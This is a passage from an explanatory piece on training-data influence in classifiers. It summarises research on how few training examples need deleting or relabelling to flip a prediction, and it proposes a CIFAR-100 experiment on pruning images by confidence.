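Influence is also spread unevenly across examples. For models that minimise squared error, Cui shows that it follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, the distribution of the square of a normally distributed value. About 5% of examples have more than four times the average influence, and together they account for about a quarter of the total. The scale is proportional to the model's error on new data, so influence varies less between examples when the model is more accurate.

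These calculations give the size of the change in other predictions but not whether it is an improvement. Cui's main analysis also assumes that every label follows the true rule, so a low-confidence example carries correct information that the model lacks. To see the effect on accuracy, Cui took features from small neural networks trained on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, created artificial examples, and measured how adding each one changed the test error of a linear classifier. The pattern resembled the one for weight movement, where misclassified examples have the most influence. But a more accurate classifier supplied the labels, so this experiment also excluded misleading examples. A mislabelled example with the same confidence would move the weights just as far, and probably in a harmful direction.

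### Is a confident prediction hard to overturn?

Two predictions can have the same confidence even though one depends on many training examples and the other on only one. In the earlier example, a new tabby gets a confidence of 0.964 because of nine training photographs. Suppose another kind of cat appears in only one training photograph, but its feature has a value of 3. In logistic regression this has the same effect on that photograph's score as nine copies with a value of 1, so a new photograph with the same feature value also gets a confidence of 0.964. Deleting that one training photograph would leave the new photograph at a confidence of 0.5, while deleting one of the nine tabbies would barely change the prediction for the new tabby.

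Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for such sets in text classification. They used logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, and the method works as follows:

1. Estimate how much removing each training text would change the predicted probability for one test text, using influence functions.
2. Sort the training texts by this effect, and add up the changes from the largest down until the total crosses the threshold between the two classes.
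3. Update the model as if those texts were gone, estimate the effects again, and look for a smaller set within the first.
4. Delete the final set and retrain to check that the prediction really changes.

The next table gives results for models that classify texts by the words they contain. The average set size covers only the test texts for which the method found a set.

| Task | Training texts | Set found | Prediction flipped after retraining | Average size of set |
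|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 99% | 91% | 177 |

When the method worked, deleting 1% to 4% of the training texts was typically enough to reverse the answer. It seldom worked on the essays, perhaps because nine in ten had the same grade and so supported the same answer. The model had mistaken praise for criticism in one film review, and deleting a single negative training review that used some of the same words reversed the answer.

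Yang, Jain and Wallace plotted the size of the set of training examples whose deletion flips a prediction against the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, for film reviews and essays. The two were correlated, so confident predictions tended to need more deletions, but deleting a small set could still flip many of them. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the set sizes are only upper limits because the method may miss a smaller set. It may also miss every such set, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a prediction is robust.

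Relabelling a training example affects a prediction more than deleting it, because relabelling removes support for one answer and adds support for the other. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) used a similar method in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* to find the texts to relabel. Flipping a prediction took an average of 139 relabelled texts or 637 deletions on film reviews, and 49 or 412 on hate speech. The earlier study reported only 151 deletions for film reviews, so these numbers depend heavily on settings such as the strength of the penalty and the choice of test texts.

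They write that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always flip a prediction, but when they retrained with the new labels, only 39% to 87% of the test predictions flipped, depending on the dataset. Their plots against predicted probability resemble those for deletion. On hate speech, changing a few labels could overturn some very confident predictions, while on some other datasets the number of labels to change followed the probability closely.

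Wrong labels also made predictions easier to overturn. When Yang, Xu and Yu randomly relabelled up to 30% of the training data, the sets of examples needed to flip a prediction became clearly smaller, although accuracy hardly fell. A model trained on noisy data may therefore be almost as accurate as before while more of its predictions depend on a handful of examples. All of these results come from linear models, for which influence estimates work best. For deep networks, K and Søgaard's results suggest that a set that flips a prediction in one training run might not flip it in the next.

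### Deleting images by confidence and checking their labels

Estimating each training image's effect on test accuracy would require training too many networks. The accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs, or 30 test images. Even with 4,000 networks, the estimate of one training image's effect would be off by about one correct answer. The last 15,000 training images together add about 380 correct answers, or 0.025 each, so the error would be about 40 times the average effect.

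Researchers could instead measure the effect of deleting groups of examples. They could sort the CIFAR-100 training set by mean confidence into ten groups of 5,000 images, then train 100 models without each group, 100 with random deletions of the same size, and 100 on the full dataset. At seven minutes each, these 1,200 runs would take about six days. Deleting 5,000 random images should lower accuracy by about 1.3 points, and 100 runs would measure that drop to within about 0.03 points. Smaller and larger deletions would show whether the groups' ranking by effect on accuracy changes with the amount deleted, which might explain why Schioppa and colleagues and Feldman and Zhang disagree.

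People would then have to check the labels in the lowest-confidence group, so that the researchers could delete the wrongly and correctly labelled images separately. The researchers should measure accuracy on test images that played no part in choosing the groups, and report it separately for rare kinds of image. If deleting the correctly labelled images in the lowest group reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number of random images, at every size of deletion, low confidence would be a good guide to cross-influence once someone has checked the labels. If it reduced accuracy more only on rare kinds of image, a company that prunes by confidence would need to decide which users' accuracy it is willing to reduce.
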